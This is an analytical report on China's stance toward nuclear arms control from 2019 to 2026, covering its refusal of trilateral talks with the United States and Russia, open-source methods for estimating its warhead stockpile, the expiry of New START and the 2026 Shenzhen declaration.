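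They argue that China might accept a formal agreement if it saw that doing so would change little in practice. That understates the difference for China, which would lose the freedom to stay silent and to decide how late to give notice. The agreement with Russia offers a way to limit that loss, since it allows two unannounced missile launches a year and expires unless both sides renew it. A version for the United States would also have to cover launches to the east and south-east to include tests like the one in 2024.

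## 2019–2020: the refusal of three-way nuclear talks

In the spring of 2019 the Trump administration wanted China to join the United States and Russia in a treaty that would limit nuclear weapons and let each party verify the others' compliance. On 10 April Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told a Senate committee that the administration wanted to bring China into New START (Wu 2019). The treaty was due to expire in February 2021 unless the American and Russian presidents extended it, which they could do for up to five years. If Washington insisted on including China, the treaty might lapse before the three countries reached an agreement.

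### The first refusals

On 3 May 2019 President Trump said he had raised a three-way deal with China during trade talks and that the Chinese "very much would like to be a part of that deal". Three days later China's foreign ministry spokesman, Geng Shuang, said China would not take part in any negotiation for a trilateral nuclear disarmament agreement, CNN (2019) reported.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on May 6, 2019* (2019) contains Geng's full answer. He said that there was "an order-of-magnitude difference" between China's nuclear force and the American and Russian ones. Outside estimates supported him. Wu gives about 290 warheads for China, 3,800 for the United States and 4,350 for Russia. Geng argued that the countries with the largest arsenals had "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament and should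 first make drastic, verifiable and irreversible cuts to create the conditions for others to join.

China had used the same phrase in its 2010 defence white paper, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*. The argument is reasonable about who should disarm first, since the United States and Russia held more than 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons. But Geng did not say how far they would have to disarm before China's turn came.

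China also declined an invitation to join American and Russian diplomats in Geneva in July. The United States then withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and American officials were talking of deploying such missiles in Asia. On 6 August Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's arms control chief, raised this as a new grievance and said China would take countermeasures if the United States deployed them there. He also confirmed that China would not join negotiations on any treaty to follow New START, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong* (2019).

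A reporter asked Fu about the American complaint that 80 to 90 per cent of China's missiles fell within the INF range. Fu did not confirm the figure, but replied that such missiles could not reach the American homeland, so Washington had little to worry about. He did not mention the American forces on Guam and in Japan, which the missiles can reach.

### Empty seats in Vienna

In December 2019 the State Department tried a smaller step by inviting China to a two-way dialogue on strategic security. *Trump Still Wants Multilateral Arms Control* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that China had not replied by March, although a spokesman said it was "always open to bilateral exchange" on the subject. On 5 March Trump promised a "bold new trilateral arms control initiative", and China rejected it the next day.

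Trump's new arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, had spent the previous three years at the Treasury, applying financial pressure to other countries. *Special Presidential Envoy Marshall Billingslea on the Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (Morrison, 2020) is the transcript of his first public event as envoy, on 21 May. Billingslea argued that China was building up quickly behind a "great wall of secrecy" and that it wanted a form of parity with the United States and Russia. He cited a US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) forecast that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade. He said that the NPT obliged China to negotiate.

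The forecast has held up well, as outside estimates of China's warheads have risen from about 290 in 2019 to about 620 in 2026. Billingslea's evidence that China sought parity was weaker, since it included a newspaper editor's call for 1,000 warheads, which he mistook for official policy. His legal argument was only partly right, because the treaty's duty to negotiate in good faith has no deadline and does not require three-way talks.

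On 8 June Billingslea invited China to join his talks with Russia in Vienna, and Beijing declined the next day. When the talks opened on 22 June, he posted a photograph of the table with Chinese flags in front of empty seats. Fu replied, "What an odd scene" (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *No Progress Toward Extending New START*). Another Chinese spokesman pointed out that the Americans had got the flag's design wrong.

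### A conditional offer and a "never"

On 8 July Fu told reporters that China would "be happy" to join the next day if the United States agreed to come down to China's level. "But actually, we know that's not going to happen," he added, according to Zhou's *Demand for trilateral nuclear talks 'unrealistic'* (2020). The State Department answered that it welcomed "China's commitment to engage in arms control negotiations". The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* reports that a Chinese spokesman compared this reply to a bright person playing dumb.

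American critics thought the offer was insincere. Zakheim (2020), in *China needs to play straight on New START nuclear treaty*, complained that China made it "knowing full well" that neither country would accept. Fu himself had said that neither would. His offer restated China's old position while putting the burden on Washington.

By August the Americans had stopped insisting that China take part in the talks immediately. They sought a political agreement with Russia that would cover all warheads and that China could join later. In October they offered to extend New START for a time if Russia froze its total number of warheads. Billingslea told Schifrin (2020) of PBS NewsHour that he expected China to participate by the time the political agreement became a treaty.

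China's tone hardened on 12 October, when Geng, by then a diplomat at the United Nations, called the proposal a trick and said China "will never participate in such a negotiation", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks* (2020). In August China's ambassador in Washington had said only that it was "not yet the right time". Three days after Geng's speech, Fu repeated that China would join if the Americans cut their arsenal to a level comparable with China's, so the "never" apparently applied to the proposal as it stood. But Fu doubted he would live to see such a reduction, so the condition made little practical difference.

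Washington and Moscow did not agree on the freeze before the American election in November. Joe Biden, who favoured a five-year extension of New START, won the election. The two governments extended the treaty for the full five years in February 2021, without any Chinese commitment.

### Fu Cong's interview

Fu gave the fullest official explanation of the refusal on 15 October 2020, to Elena Chernenko of the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The transcript is the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020). He said that nuclear transparency had two aspects, doctrine and numbers. On doctrine he called China the most transparent of the nuclear-weapon states, because its no-first-use pledge was unconditional. On numbers he defended ambiguity, and gave several reasons for it:

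- The United States treated China as its biggest competitor and had about 6,000 warheads.
- It refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, and had widened the circumstances in which it might use them, for instance in response to a cyberattack.
- It was building missile defences, which could weaken China's ability to retaliate.
- It planned to put intermediate-range missiles near China, which would threaten the survival of China's nuclear forces.

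Under these conditions, he concluded, "you can't expect China to be both transparent in doctrine and transparent in numbers".

A country that has promised not to use nuclear weapons first has more reason to hide them than one that might use them early, so there is some logic in linking the two. But being open about doctrine does not make China's weapons more vulnerable, nor does it make publishing their total more dangerous. The argument for secrecy therefore depends on the threats Fu listed.

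Some of Fu's reasons support the refusal better than others. The American first-use policy makes the survival of China's weapons more important, but Fu did not say that China would publish its numbers if Washington changed the policy. The missiles planned for Asia would endanger launchers whose positions the Americans knew, but a national total would not reveal those positions. Missile defence is his best reason, because an enemy who did not know how many missiles would survive could not be sure of having enough interceptors. But the same uncertainty could lead the Americans to plan for a high number and build more interceptors, which China wants to prevent.

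Fu's main argument, that there was a huge gap, depended on foreign estimates of a number that his own government knew. He cited the Pentagon's estimate that China had warheads in the "low 200s", then said he could not confirm any estimate. He also objected to the American description of China as the third-largest nuclear power and grouped it with Britain and France, but said he did not know whether China had more weapons than they did.

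He was more forthcoming about what China would discuss with the United States, listing strategic stability, nuclear risk reduction, no first use and missile defence. China would insist on discussing missile defence, and also wanted the P5 to take it up along with outer space. He asked that talks rest on "equality and mutual respect". Discussing these subjects would not require either country to declare its weapons, though talks on missile defence could lead to limits on American systems.

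### Unequal arsenals and declared numbers

The gap in warhead numbers is a much stronger argument against some agreements than others. The table uses April 2020 estimates cited in *China and Nuclear Arms Control* (Savelyev, 2020): 320 warheads for China, 3,800 for the United States and 4,312 for Russia.

| Agreement | Effect on China | Effect on the United States and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Each country removes 500 warheads | Impossible, because it has too few | They keep about 3,300 and 3,800 |
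| New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for each | Room for a large build-up | No further cuts |
| Equal stockpiles at China's level | No cuts | Cuts of about 92 and 93 per cent |
| All three freeze their stockpiles | Stays at 320 | They stay at 3,800 and 4,312 |
| All three declare their totals | No limit | No limit |

Fu's objection is decisive against the first agreement and strong against a freeze, which would make China's inferiority permanent. Americans had their own objection to the second agreement. Thomas Countryman, a former State Department official who chaired the Arms Control Association's board, told Congress in July 2019 that it would mean approving a fivefold increase in China's stockpile. But an exchange of totals would not require China to give up any warheads or accept a lower limit than anyone else. To justify refusing one, China has to show that disclosure itself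 would endanger a small force.

China's own condition is that the two larger powers come down to its level, but Savelyev points out that China does not say what that level is, or whether it would count all their warheads or only the strategic ones. The United States could not have met this condition without a Chinese declaration or a guess at the size of China's arsenal, unlike the 50 per cent cut that Beijing demanded in 1982.

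Savelyev, a researcher at a Moscow institute, nevertheless makes the best case for the refusal. He thinks disclosure and inspection threaten China more than any cut to its arsenal would. A treaty like New START would require China to reveal where its weapons were, report when it moved them and let foreign inspectors into its missile tunnels. The no-first-use pledge would then lose its force, because an attacker could destroy every weapon China needed to retaliate. To protect itself, China would have to build many more weapons or prepare to launch them on warning of an attack.

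This reasoning is persuasive about coordinates and inspections but is a weak argument against publishing a total, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of how hidden numbers deter. It also assumes that disclosure would require a large build-up, but China has since expanded its arsenal without disclosing anything.

Wu, who had earlier proposed publishing an upper limit on China's stockpile, agreed that American and Russian inspection methods would undermine the country's deterrent. But he attributed China's secrecy to political and cultural tradition and thought it could be much more open. He also thought the three countries would need a new counting rule for stored warheads. Under New START's rules, China would have had about 20 deployed warheads in 2019, one for each bomber.

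### Was the proposal a pretext?

Fu accused Washington of using China as an excuse to leave New START. Some Americans suspected the same. Countryman saw no realistic chance of a three-way agreement before the treaty expired and called the demand a "poison pill". In May 2019, John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, said an extension was unlikely. Russia offered to extend the treaty without conditions, which would have required only an exchange of diplomatic notes. As late as September 2020, Billingslea said his government would be "extremely happy" to let the treaty expire if Russia rejected a wider deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Prospect for Arms Control Deal*.

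The later American offers fit the accusation less well. The administration could already have used China's refusal as an excuse to let New START expire, but it dropped its demand that China join the talks immediately and proposed extending the treaty in return for a freeze. It may have hoped to use the deadline to get more from Moscow. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, agreed that China should be involved but wanted the treaty extended anyway, which shows that a government could sincerely want China included without putting New START at risk.

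The accusation explains at most why China rejected this proposal at this time, whatever the American motive was. The 2021 extension kept New START in force for five more years and removed the supposed pretext. China still did not declare the size of its nuclear arsenal, and it has again refused three-way talks since 2025.

### What Washington offered

The United States never gave China a detailed written proposal. Billingslea said in May 2020 that he was less interested in what China wanted than in "what China needs to do". The only inducement he mentioned was that negotiating with the United States and Russia would let China be seen as a great power. Fu replied in October that China had no wish to become a nuclear superpower.

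Washington offered no limits on the weapons that worried Beijing most. Billingslea said that Trump would not permit limits on missile defence and that he could not imagine a Russian offer that would change this. He also rejected a moratorium on INF-range missiles. In October he proposed a freeze that would have limited American warheads, but he offered it to Russia, and extending it to China would have preserved the gap Fu complained about.

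Threats were no more likely to work. Billingslea had said that the United States knew how to spend an adversary "into oblivion". Tong Zhao (2020), in *View From Beijing*, replied that Chinese leaders expected to win a long competition and already suspected that arms control was something the strong impose on the weak. He advised Washington to make concrete offers privately, including limits on its own air- and sea-launched missiles. He also suggested a joint study of whether the United States could build a missile defence that worked against North Korea but not China.

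The lack of an offer is a good reason to refuse a treaty but a weaker reason to refuse to attend a first meeting, where China could have asked for the limits it wanted.

### Moscow's position

Russia had once made an argument similar to Washington's. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had complained that Moscow could not keep limiting its weapons with the Americans while other countries built up theirs. But on 8 November 2019 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia respected China's refusal and called it "openly provocative" to make Chinese consent a condition for progress. In June 2020 Russia's ambassador in Washington said, "We will not force our Chinese friends."

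Savelyev suggests that a three-way treaty was unattractive to China and Russia because it would define them as potential adversaries, each measuring its weapons against the other's. Moscow also insisted that Britain and France join any wider talks. Billingslea answered that China's build-up was a much greater threat than the British and French arsenals. His case rested on the growth of China's stockpile, which was then about the same size as France's. When Chernenko asked Fu whether British and French participation would make China more willing to join, Fu called the question hypothetical and talked about the P5 instead.

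### The case for attending

Some specialists who accepted China's complaints still thought it should have joined the talks. In July 2019 George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment telephoned an unnamed, well-regarded nuclear expert in Beijing. In *What's in it for China?* (2019), Perkovich writes that the expert found the idea of adding China to New START strange and dismissed the DIA's forecast, saying that its earlier ones had always been too high.

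But the expert thought China should join the talks and make an offer of its own. If the DIA expected China to have 600 warheads in ten years, China could promise not to build that many, provided the United States and Russia cut their arsenals to 600. Perkovich told him that neither country would seriously consider it. The expert then asked what Washington planned to offer China, and Perkovich, who had put the question to officials, had no answer.

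The expert believed that such a public exchange would show the world who was blocking disarmament. He did not expect China's leaders to try it, because they feared that agreeing to one American demand would lead to more. His proposal would also have required China to accept a numerical limit and, presumably, some way for others to check it. Outside estimates indicate that China passed 600 warheads within about six years, but China has never confirmed the figure.

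## Estimating China's arsenal without declarations

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so foreign analysts have to estimate it. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI, estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also gives about 620, but this adds little confirmation because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both estimates.

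Analysts first count missile launchers, submarines and bombers, mainly in satellite images, and assign a number of warheads to each type. They then work out how many warheads China could make from its plutonium and uranium, and compare the result with official statements and leaks.

### Counting launchers and silos

Fixed installations show up clearly in satellite images. China builds its missile bases to similar designs, so an analyst who has studied one can often recognise another. Kristensen and colleagues estimate from the number of garages at certain bases that China has about 28 mobile launchers for the DF-41, a large intercontinental missile. The estimate assumes that the garages are full and that no launchers are hidden elsewhere.

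The number of missiles on submarines is easier to estimate. When China's two newest missile submarines appeared with a larger hump behind the tower, some observers suspected that they carried 16 missiles instead of 12. Later satellite images showed 12 tubes on each.

Missile launchers can be hard to count while they are under construction. The Pentagon's 2025 report gives China 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles, while Kristensen and colleagues count 475. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon includes unfinished launchers.

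The biggest risk is overlooking a whole site. In March 2020 China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. The public learned of them in 2021, when researchers at FAS and other organisations found them on commercial satellite images. The field at Yumen, in Gansu province, has 120 silos, the one at Hami, in Xinjiang, has 110, and the one near Ordos, which analysts call the Yulin field, has 90. China had only 18 silos for its older DF-5 missiles. The new silos at Yumen and Hami stand about three kilometres apart in an almost perfect triangular grid, so once analysts have recognised a few, the rest are easier to find.

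It is much harder to tell whether a silo contains a missile. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading. Korda suggests the Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted communications. Crews could also have loaded missiles on days when no commercial satellite took a usable picture.

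In April and May 2024 the FAS team saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for crews to load missiles beneath them. The images alone did not show what the covers were for, but American intelligence had reported a few months earlier that some silo lids did not work properly, so the team concluded that workers were probably repairing the lids.

### Assigning warheads

To estimate the number of warheads from the number of launchers, analysts have to decide which launchers have a nuclear role and how many warheads each missile carries. They can learn little about either from satellite images. Kristensen and colleagues assume that about a third of the 300 launchers for the dual-use DF-26 have a nuclear mission.

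Analysts also had to work out which missile the new silos were for. China displayed a canister marked "DF-31BJ" at its parade in September 2025. The J probably stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for a well, which the armed forces also use to mean a silo. This suggests the silos are for the DF-31B, but the Pentagon refers more cautiously to "DF-31 class" missiles.

American officials disagree about how many warheads China's DF-31A missile can carry. In 2020 the US Air Force's missile intelligence centre credited it with one. In March 2023 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress that it could carry several. Kristensen and colleagues still count one, partly because a heavier load would shorten the missile's range.

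The table below condenses *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*.

| Weapon | Launchers | Assumption | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 | 300 | One warhead for about a third of them | 100 |
| DF-5A and DF-5C | 11 | One each | 11 |
| DF-5B | 12 | Five each | 60 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG | 104 | One each | 104 |
| DF-31B, mostly for the new silos | 320 | China has made about half the warheads it will need | 150 |
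| DF-41 | 28 | Three each | 84 |
| JL-3 submarine missiles | 72 | One each | 72 |
| H-6N bombers | 20 | One each | 20 |
| Made for weapons not yet in service | – | – | 19 |
| Total | 867 | | 620 |

Without the 150 warheads for the new silos, the total would be 470. The next table keeps those 470 constant and varies how many silos hold armed missiles and how many warheads each missile carries.

| Silos with armed missiles | One warhead each | Two each | Three each |
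|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 570 | 670 | 770 |
| 160 | 630 | 790 | 950 |
| 240 | 710 | 950 | 1,190 |
| 320 | 790 | 1,110 | 1,430 |

The totals range from 570 to 1,430, all consistent with the same satellite images. The right-hand column, which would probably require DF-41s in the silos, is the least likely. The Pentagon thought in 2024 that China was considering this option. The other rows of the FAS table are also uncertain. The total would rise by 200 if every DF-26 launcher had a nuclear warhead, and fall by 56 if each DF-41 carried only one warhead.

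Kristensen and colleagues based the figure of 150 on the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads, not on observation of the silos. They explain that they could reproduce that estimate from the forces they could see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Their total therefore depends partly on the Pentagon's, and the agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. They themselves warn that published estimates can build on each other in this way until they form an echo chamber.

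### Setting a limit from plutonium and uranium

A modern thermonuclear warhead normally uses plutonium in its first stage and highly enriched uranium in its second, so China's stock of each limits how many warheads it can have.

*China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017) reconstructs the production history from Chinese publications. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou made weapons uranium from 1964 until about 1980, but no Chinese publication gives its capacity in the early years. Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the first American bomb, estimated in 1971 that the plant might have started at about 136 kilograms a year. He based this on an American plant. In 1972 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated 150 to 330 kilograms a year.

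Zhang estimated the Lanzhou plant's output from reports of when it reached its design capacity and how much its engineers later improved it. Enrichment is measured in separative work units, which express the effort needed to separate the useful isotope, uranium-235, from the rest. He calculated that the plant could have produced 1.2 million units by the end of 1979, enough for about 6.4 tonnes of weapons uranium.

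This result assumes that the waste contained 0.3 per cent uranium-235. If the plant's operators had left 0.4 per cent in the waste, the same effort would have yielded about 7 tonnes, over half a tonne more, but would have used more natural uranium.

Zhang made similar estimates for the second enrichment plant, at Heping, and for the plutonium reactors at Jiuquan and Guangyuan. He then subtracted what China had used in nuclear tests and, for plutonium, what it had lost in processing. He estimated the stock at 14 ± 3 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 ± 0.6 tonnes of plutonium. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) still puts the plutonium at about 3 tonnes.

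The amount of plutonium in a Chinese warhead is secret. The table shows how many warheads the estimated stock would allow at three illustrative amounts per warhead, with totals rounded to the nearest five.

| Plutonium per warhead | Stock of 2.3 tonnes | Stock of 2.9 tonnes | Stock of 3.5 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 765 | 965 | 1,165 |
| 4 kg | 575 | 725 | 875 |
| 6 kg | 385 | 485 | 585 |

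Uranium sets a separate limit. If each warhead also needed 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, 14 tonnes would be enough for 700 warheads. At 4 kilograms of plutonium per warhead, China would run out of uranium slightly before plutonium.

If China has 620 warheads and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium, the warheads contain at most 4.7 kilograms each on average. With 1,000 warheads, the average would be at most 2.9 kilograms. Kristensen and colleagues think existing stocks could support about 1,000 warheads by around 2030. That would require either efficient warhead designs or a plutonium stock near the top of Zhang's range.

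The limit that plutonium places on China's arsenal is uncertain. The Arms Control Association cites a 2015 estimate by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, which gave China 18 tonnes of highly enriched uranium but only 1.8 tonnes of plutonium, enough for 450 warheads at 4 kilograms each. A later revision raised the plutonium estimate to 2.9 tonnes, enough for 725 warheads. Analysts revised the figure because they had learned more about production that ended 30 years earlier, not because of any known new production for weapons. The 2015 estimate had a margin of half a tonne, so the top of its range, 2.3 tonnes, is the bottom of the new one.

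James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment estimated in July 2020 that China could produce about 450 warheads, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor. If today's estimate of 620 warheads is right, China has used less material per warhead than he assumed, had more material to start with, or made more since.

New production is the hardest of these to rule out. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, was puzzled that the plutonium estimate had not changed in three years while estimates of the arsenal rose by 60 to 100 warheads a year. The two trends are compatible because the plutonium figure includes both material already in warheads and material available for new ones, so China can build warheads from its existing stock without changing the total. That stock is limited, however, and in 2024 the Pentagon expected that China would probably need new plutonium before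 the end of the decade.

The foundation estimates that China's civil plants could provide enough plutonium for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, if China disregarded the political risks. China no longer declares its civil plutonium, so outsiders have no official figure for judging whether any is missing.

### Official statements and the Pentagon's figures

The US Department of Defense, which has access to secret intelligence, reports to Congress on China's forces every year. In 2020 it put China's stockpile in the "low 200s". In November 2021 it forecast 700 deliverable warheads by 2027 and as many as 1,000 by 2030. Its 2022 report said the stockpile had passed 400 and might reach about 1,500 by 2035. Its stockpile estimate rose to more than 500 in 2023 and more than 600 in 2024.

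*Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the latest edition of the US Department of Defense's report, states that China's stockpile "remained in the low 600s through 2024" (quoted by Korda) because production had slowed. The department still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but it has not repeated its 2022 forecast of 1,500.

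The Pentagon's figures suggest that China's arsenal roughly tripled in four years, but the starting point is disputed. Kristensen told ExchangeMonitor in 2020 that the Pentagon's number was lower than the 290 warheads he and his colleagues had counted at the end of 2019. An increase from 290 to about 600 would still be a doubling.

The forecast for 2030 is also uncertain. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon appears to have extended the growth rate from 2019 to 2023. SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 warheads in 2025, and El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) points out that China would have to build several times faster to reach 1,000. Starting from 620 in January 2026, it would need to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by January 2030. But the estimate is so uncertain that a rise of 20 may not reflect a year's production.

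The Pentagon rarely publishes its evidence, because doing so could expose its sources. Kristensen and colleagues think that official American statements can reflect institutional bias and worst-case thinking. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that the department has underestimated the growth of China's arsenal. Chinese officials call the American figures exaggerated but offer none of their own.

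China's foreign ministry gave outsiders a clue in April 2004, when it published a fact sheet stating that China "possesses the smallest nuclear arsenal" among the nuclear-weapon states. In Arms Control Wonk's *How Many Chinese Nuclear Weapons Redux* (2005), the American specialist Jeffrey Lewis inferred that China had fewer than 200 warheads, because most analysts then attributed 200 to Britain. Most published estimates for China were about 400, though Lewis preferred about 100. The Federation of American Scientists later reported that the stockpile seemed to be about 200 warheads, half as large as previously thought.

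The ministry did not say whether "arsenal" meant all warheads or only those ready for use, and Britain later declared quite different ceilings for the two. Such a comparison is also useful only while the other country publishes its numbers.

### Estimates that went wrong

In 1984 the DIA estimated that China had between 150 and 360 warheads and could have more than 800 by 1994. Its actual arsenal in 1994 was far smaller. In 1999 the agency forecast more than 460 warheads by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. By the Pentagon's later figures, China passed 460 around 2022 or 2023, so the second forecast was only a few years early.

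In 2011, a Georgetown University team estimated that China had 3,000 warheads, based on the vast network of tunnels it had dug for its missile forces. Tunnels are poor evidence of warhead numbers because they can hold conventional missiles, decoys or nothing. Wu's objection about material also still holds. Even if China had 2.9 tonnes of plutonium, more than analysts credited it with at the time, 3,000 warheads would have less than one kilogram each.

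These mistakes made it easier to dismiss later warnings, as George Perkovich's contact in Beijing did with the DIA's forecast in 2019. China began building the silo fields within a year of that conversation. The DIA's record was a good reason to ask for evidence, but no one could use it to predict what China would do next.

### What only China could settle

Analysts can establish some of these quantities from outside with considerable confidence. For others they would need China's help.

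| Quantity | What outsiders can learn | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Silos and bases | Number and location of those they have found | A full list, with visits to suspected undeclared sites |
| Missile submarines | Number of boats and tubes | Little more is needed |
| Mobile launchers | A rough number, from garages and exercises | A list of individual launchers, with spot checks |
| Missiles in silos | Very little from commercial images | A list of loaded silos, with inspectors opening a sample |
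| Nuclear share of the DF-26 force | An assumption, such as one-third | Declared roles, with inspections of bases and warhead stores |
| Warheads per missile | At best, the most that it could carry | A declared number, with counts on selected missiles |
| Warheads in storage | Some possible storage sites, but not their contents | A declared inventory, with inspections of the stores |
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Past production, to within about a fifth | Production records, with measurements at the plants |

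Stored warheads are the hardest part of the arsenal to estimate, and nearly all of China's warheads are believed to be in storage. Satellite images from March 2026 show two new tunnel entrances at Yumen, near what FAS takes to be the field's headquarters. The tunnels might be for storing warheads, but the images do not show what is inside.

Inspections without a declaration would not help much either. If inspectors opened ten of the 320 new silos at random and found missiles in five, the best estimate would be that 160 silos were loaded, but because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 260.

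If China first declared which 160 silos were empty, the same ten visits would be much more useful. If it had lied about 40 of them, inspectors who opened ten of the 160 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missile.

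## 2021–2026: the build-up, the end of New START and the Shenzhen declaration

China's government barely acknowledged the silo fields that researchers found in 2021, and the United States had no regular talks with China where it could raise them. In November 2023, American and Chinese delegations met for what Beijing called "consultations" on arms control and non-proliferation. The Americans pushed for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for steps to reduce strategic risks, according to ECFR, but the meeting reportedly made little progress.

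### The suspension of July 2024

In July 2024 China suspended the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The white paper of November 2025 from China's State Council Information Office puts preventing crises ahead of managing them, and calls it hypocritical to provoke confrontation while asking for risk reduction. According to Rust, American officials tend to think that guardrails will improve relations, while Chinese officials want to improve relations first so that crises do not arise. In Beijing's view, arming Taiwan helps cause the crisis that Washington then offers to manage, which is why it connects the sales to nuclear risk. But this policy stops the talks when relations are bad, which is when the two governments are most likely to misread each other.

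China had given up a meeting where Americans could ask about its arsenal, but it continued other nuclear diplomacy in which it chose the subject or how much to disclose. That month it submitted a paper to an NPT meeting, asking the five nuclear-weapon states to conclude a treaty on mutual no first use or at least issue a political statement. In August it took over as coordinator of the P5 process, and in September it warned the United States before firing a missile into the Pacific.

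### The white paper's account of the build-up

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and soon said he wanted to discuss arms limits with both Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. That August he predicted that China would be willing to join talks on "denuclearisation". Two days later China's foreign ministry called the idea "neither reasonable nor realistic", TRT World reported. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that Chinese and American nuclear forces were "not at the same level at all" and that the two countries' security environments and nuclear policies were totally different. China could still cite the differences in security environment and policy if its arsenal grew to match the American one.

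The white paper followed in November. It describes a "lean and effective" force and lists what China is improving: early warning, command and control, missiles' ability to penetrate defences, rapid response, and survivability. It gives no figure for the force's present or planned size, although in it China promises never to enter a nuclear arms race over spending, quantity or scale. As signs of restraint, it mentions China's small number of nuclear tests and the closure of old weapons facilities in Chongqing and Qinghai. The tests and closures came long before China dug the new silos, so they are poor evidence about the current build-up.

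The phrase "rapid response" is more informative. American intelligence agencies believe China is preparing to launch its silo-based missiles on warning, which means firing them after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. According to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), the wording is relevant to this claim but does not confirm it.

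### New START expires

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. His offer did not include the data exchange and inspections that Russia had halted. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, suggested that Trump propose resuming them in reply, so that each side would have fresh information when the treaty ended. Trump declined Putin's offer, and his officials said they wanted talks that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

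New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, expressed regret and said that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" (CCTV+, *China-FM Briefing/Russia/USA/Nuclear Treaty*, 2026). *China expresses regret over expiration of New START* (Mo, 2026) reports that he also urged Washington to respond positively to Russia's offer. China was asking the United States to keep accepting a numerical limit while it accepted none itself, which is consistent with its view that the largest powers should disarm first.

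The next day, in the speech where he accused China of secret nuclear testing, Thomas DiNanno named two American priorities, which were to address the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile and to cover all Russian nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that he also said the United States could draw on its non-deployed nuclear capacity if the president ordered it. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that China's forces were "not on the same scale" as those of the United States and Russia. He accused Washington of exaggerating China's expansion to shift "its own responsibility for nuclear disarmament", according to Fortune (2026).

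DiNanno's remark about non-deployed weapons gave Shen's argument some support, since the United States could now deploy more warheads without breaking a treaty. It also made China's condition of American cuts even less likely to be met, because Washington was discussing increases.

Later in February Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked China to join an agreement with the United States and Russia. Infobae reported that Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, called this unfair, irrational and unworkable, and said Washington was using a supposed Chinese threat as a pretext for its military deployments in Asia. She gave nearly the same answer on 16 October, when Trump said he was already discussing denuclearisation with China and Russia. Ifeng, a Chinese news site, reported her last word as "impossible", while China News Service reported it as "not feasible". Both versions include "at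 this stage".

China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, Li Chijiang, told the United Nations the same day that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" should make drastic cuts, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). The white paper had used the plural, "states", a year earlier. Li evidently meant the United States, but outside estimates give Russia a slightly larger total, so a demand based on arsenal size would have to include Russia too.

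### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi, Putin and Trump met on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. In an interview before the meeting, Trump agreed he would propose inspections in all three countries as part of a deal to cut nuclear weapons, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China*. The article also says China had denied October reports that American and Chinese officials had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. One source in those reports said the idea came from Chinese officials. The denial may mean that the source was wrong, or that Beijing did not want to confirm an informal conversation.

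The declaration has four numbered points, and Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) takes up less than a page. The first three cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum products, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, which is two sentences long, the leaders repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement against nuclear war and said their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation.

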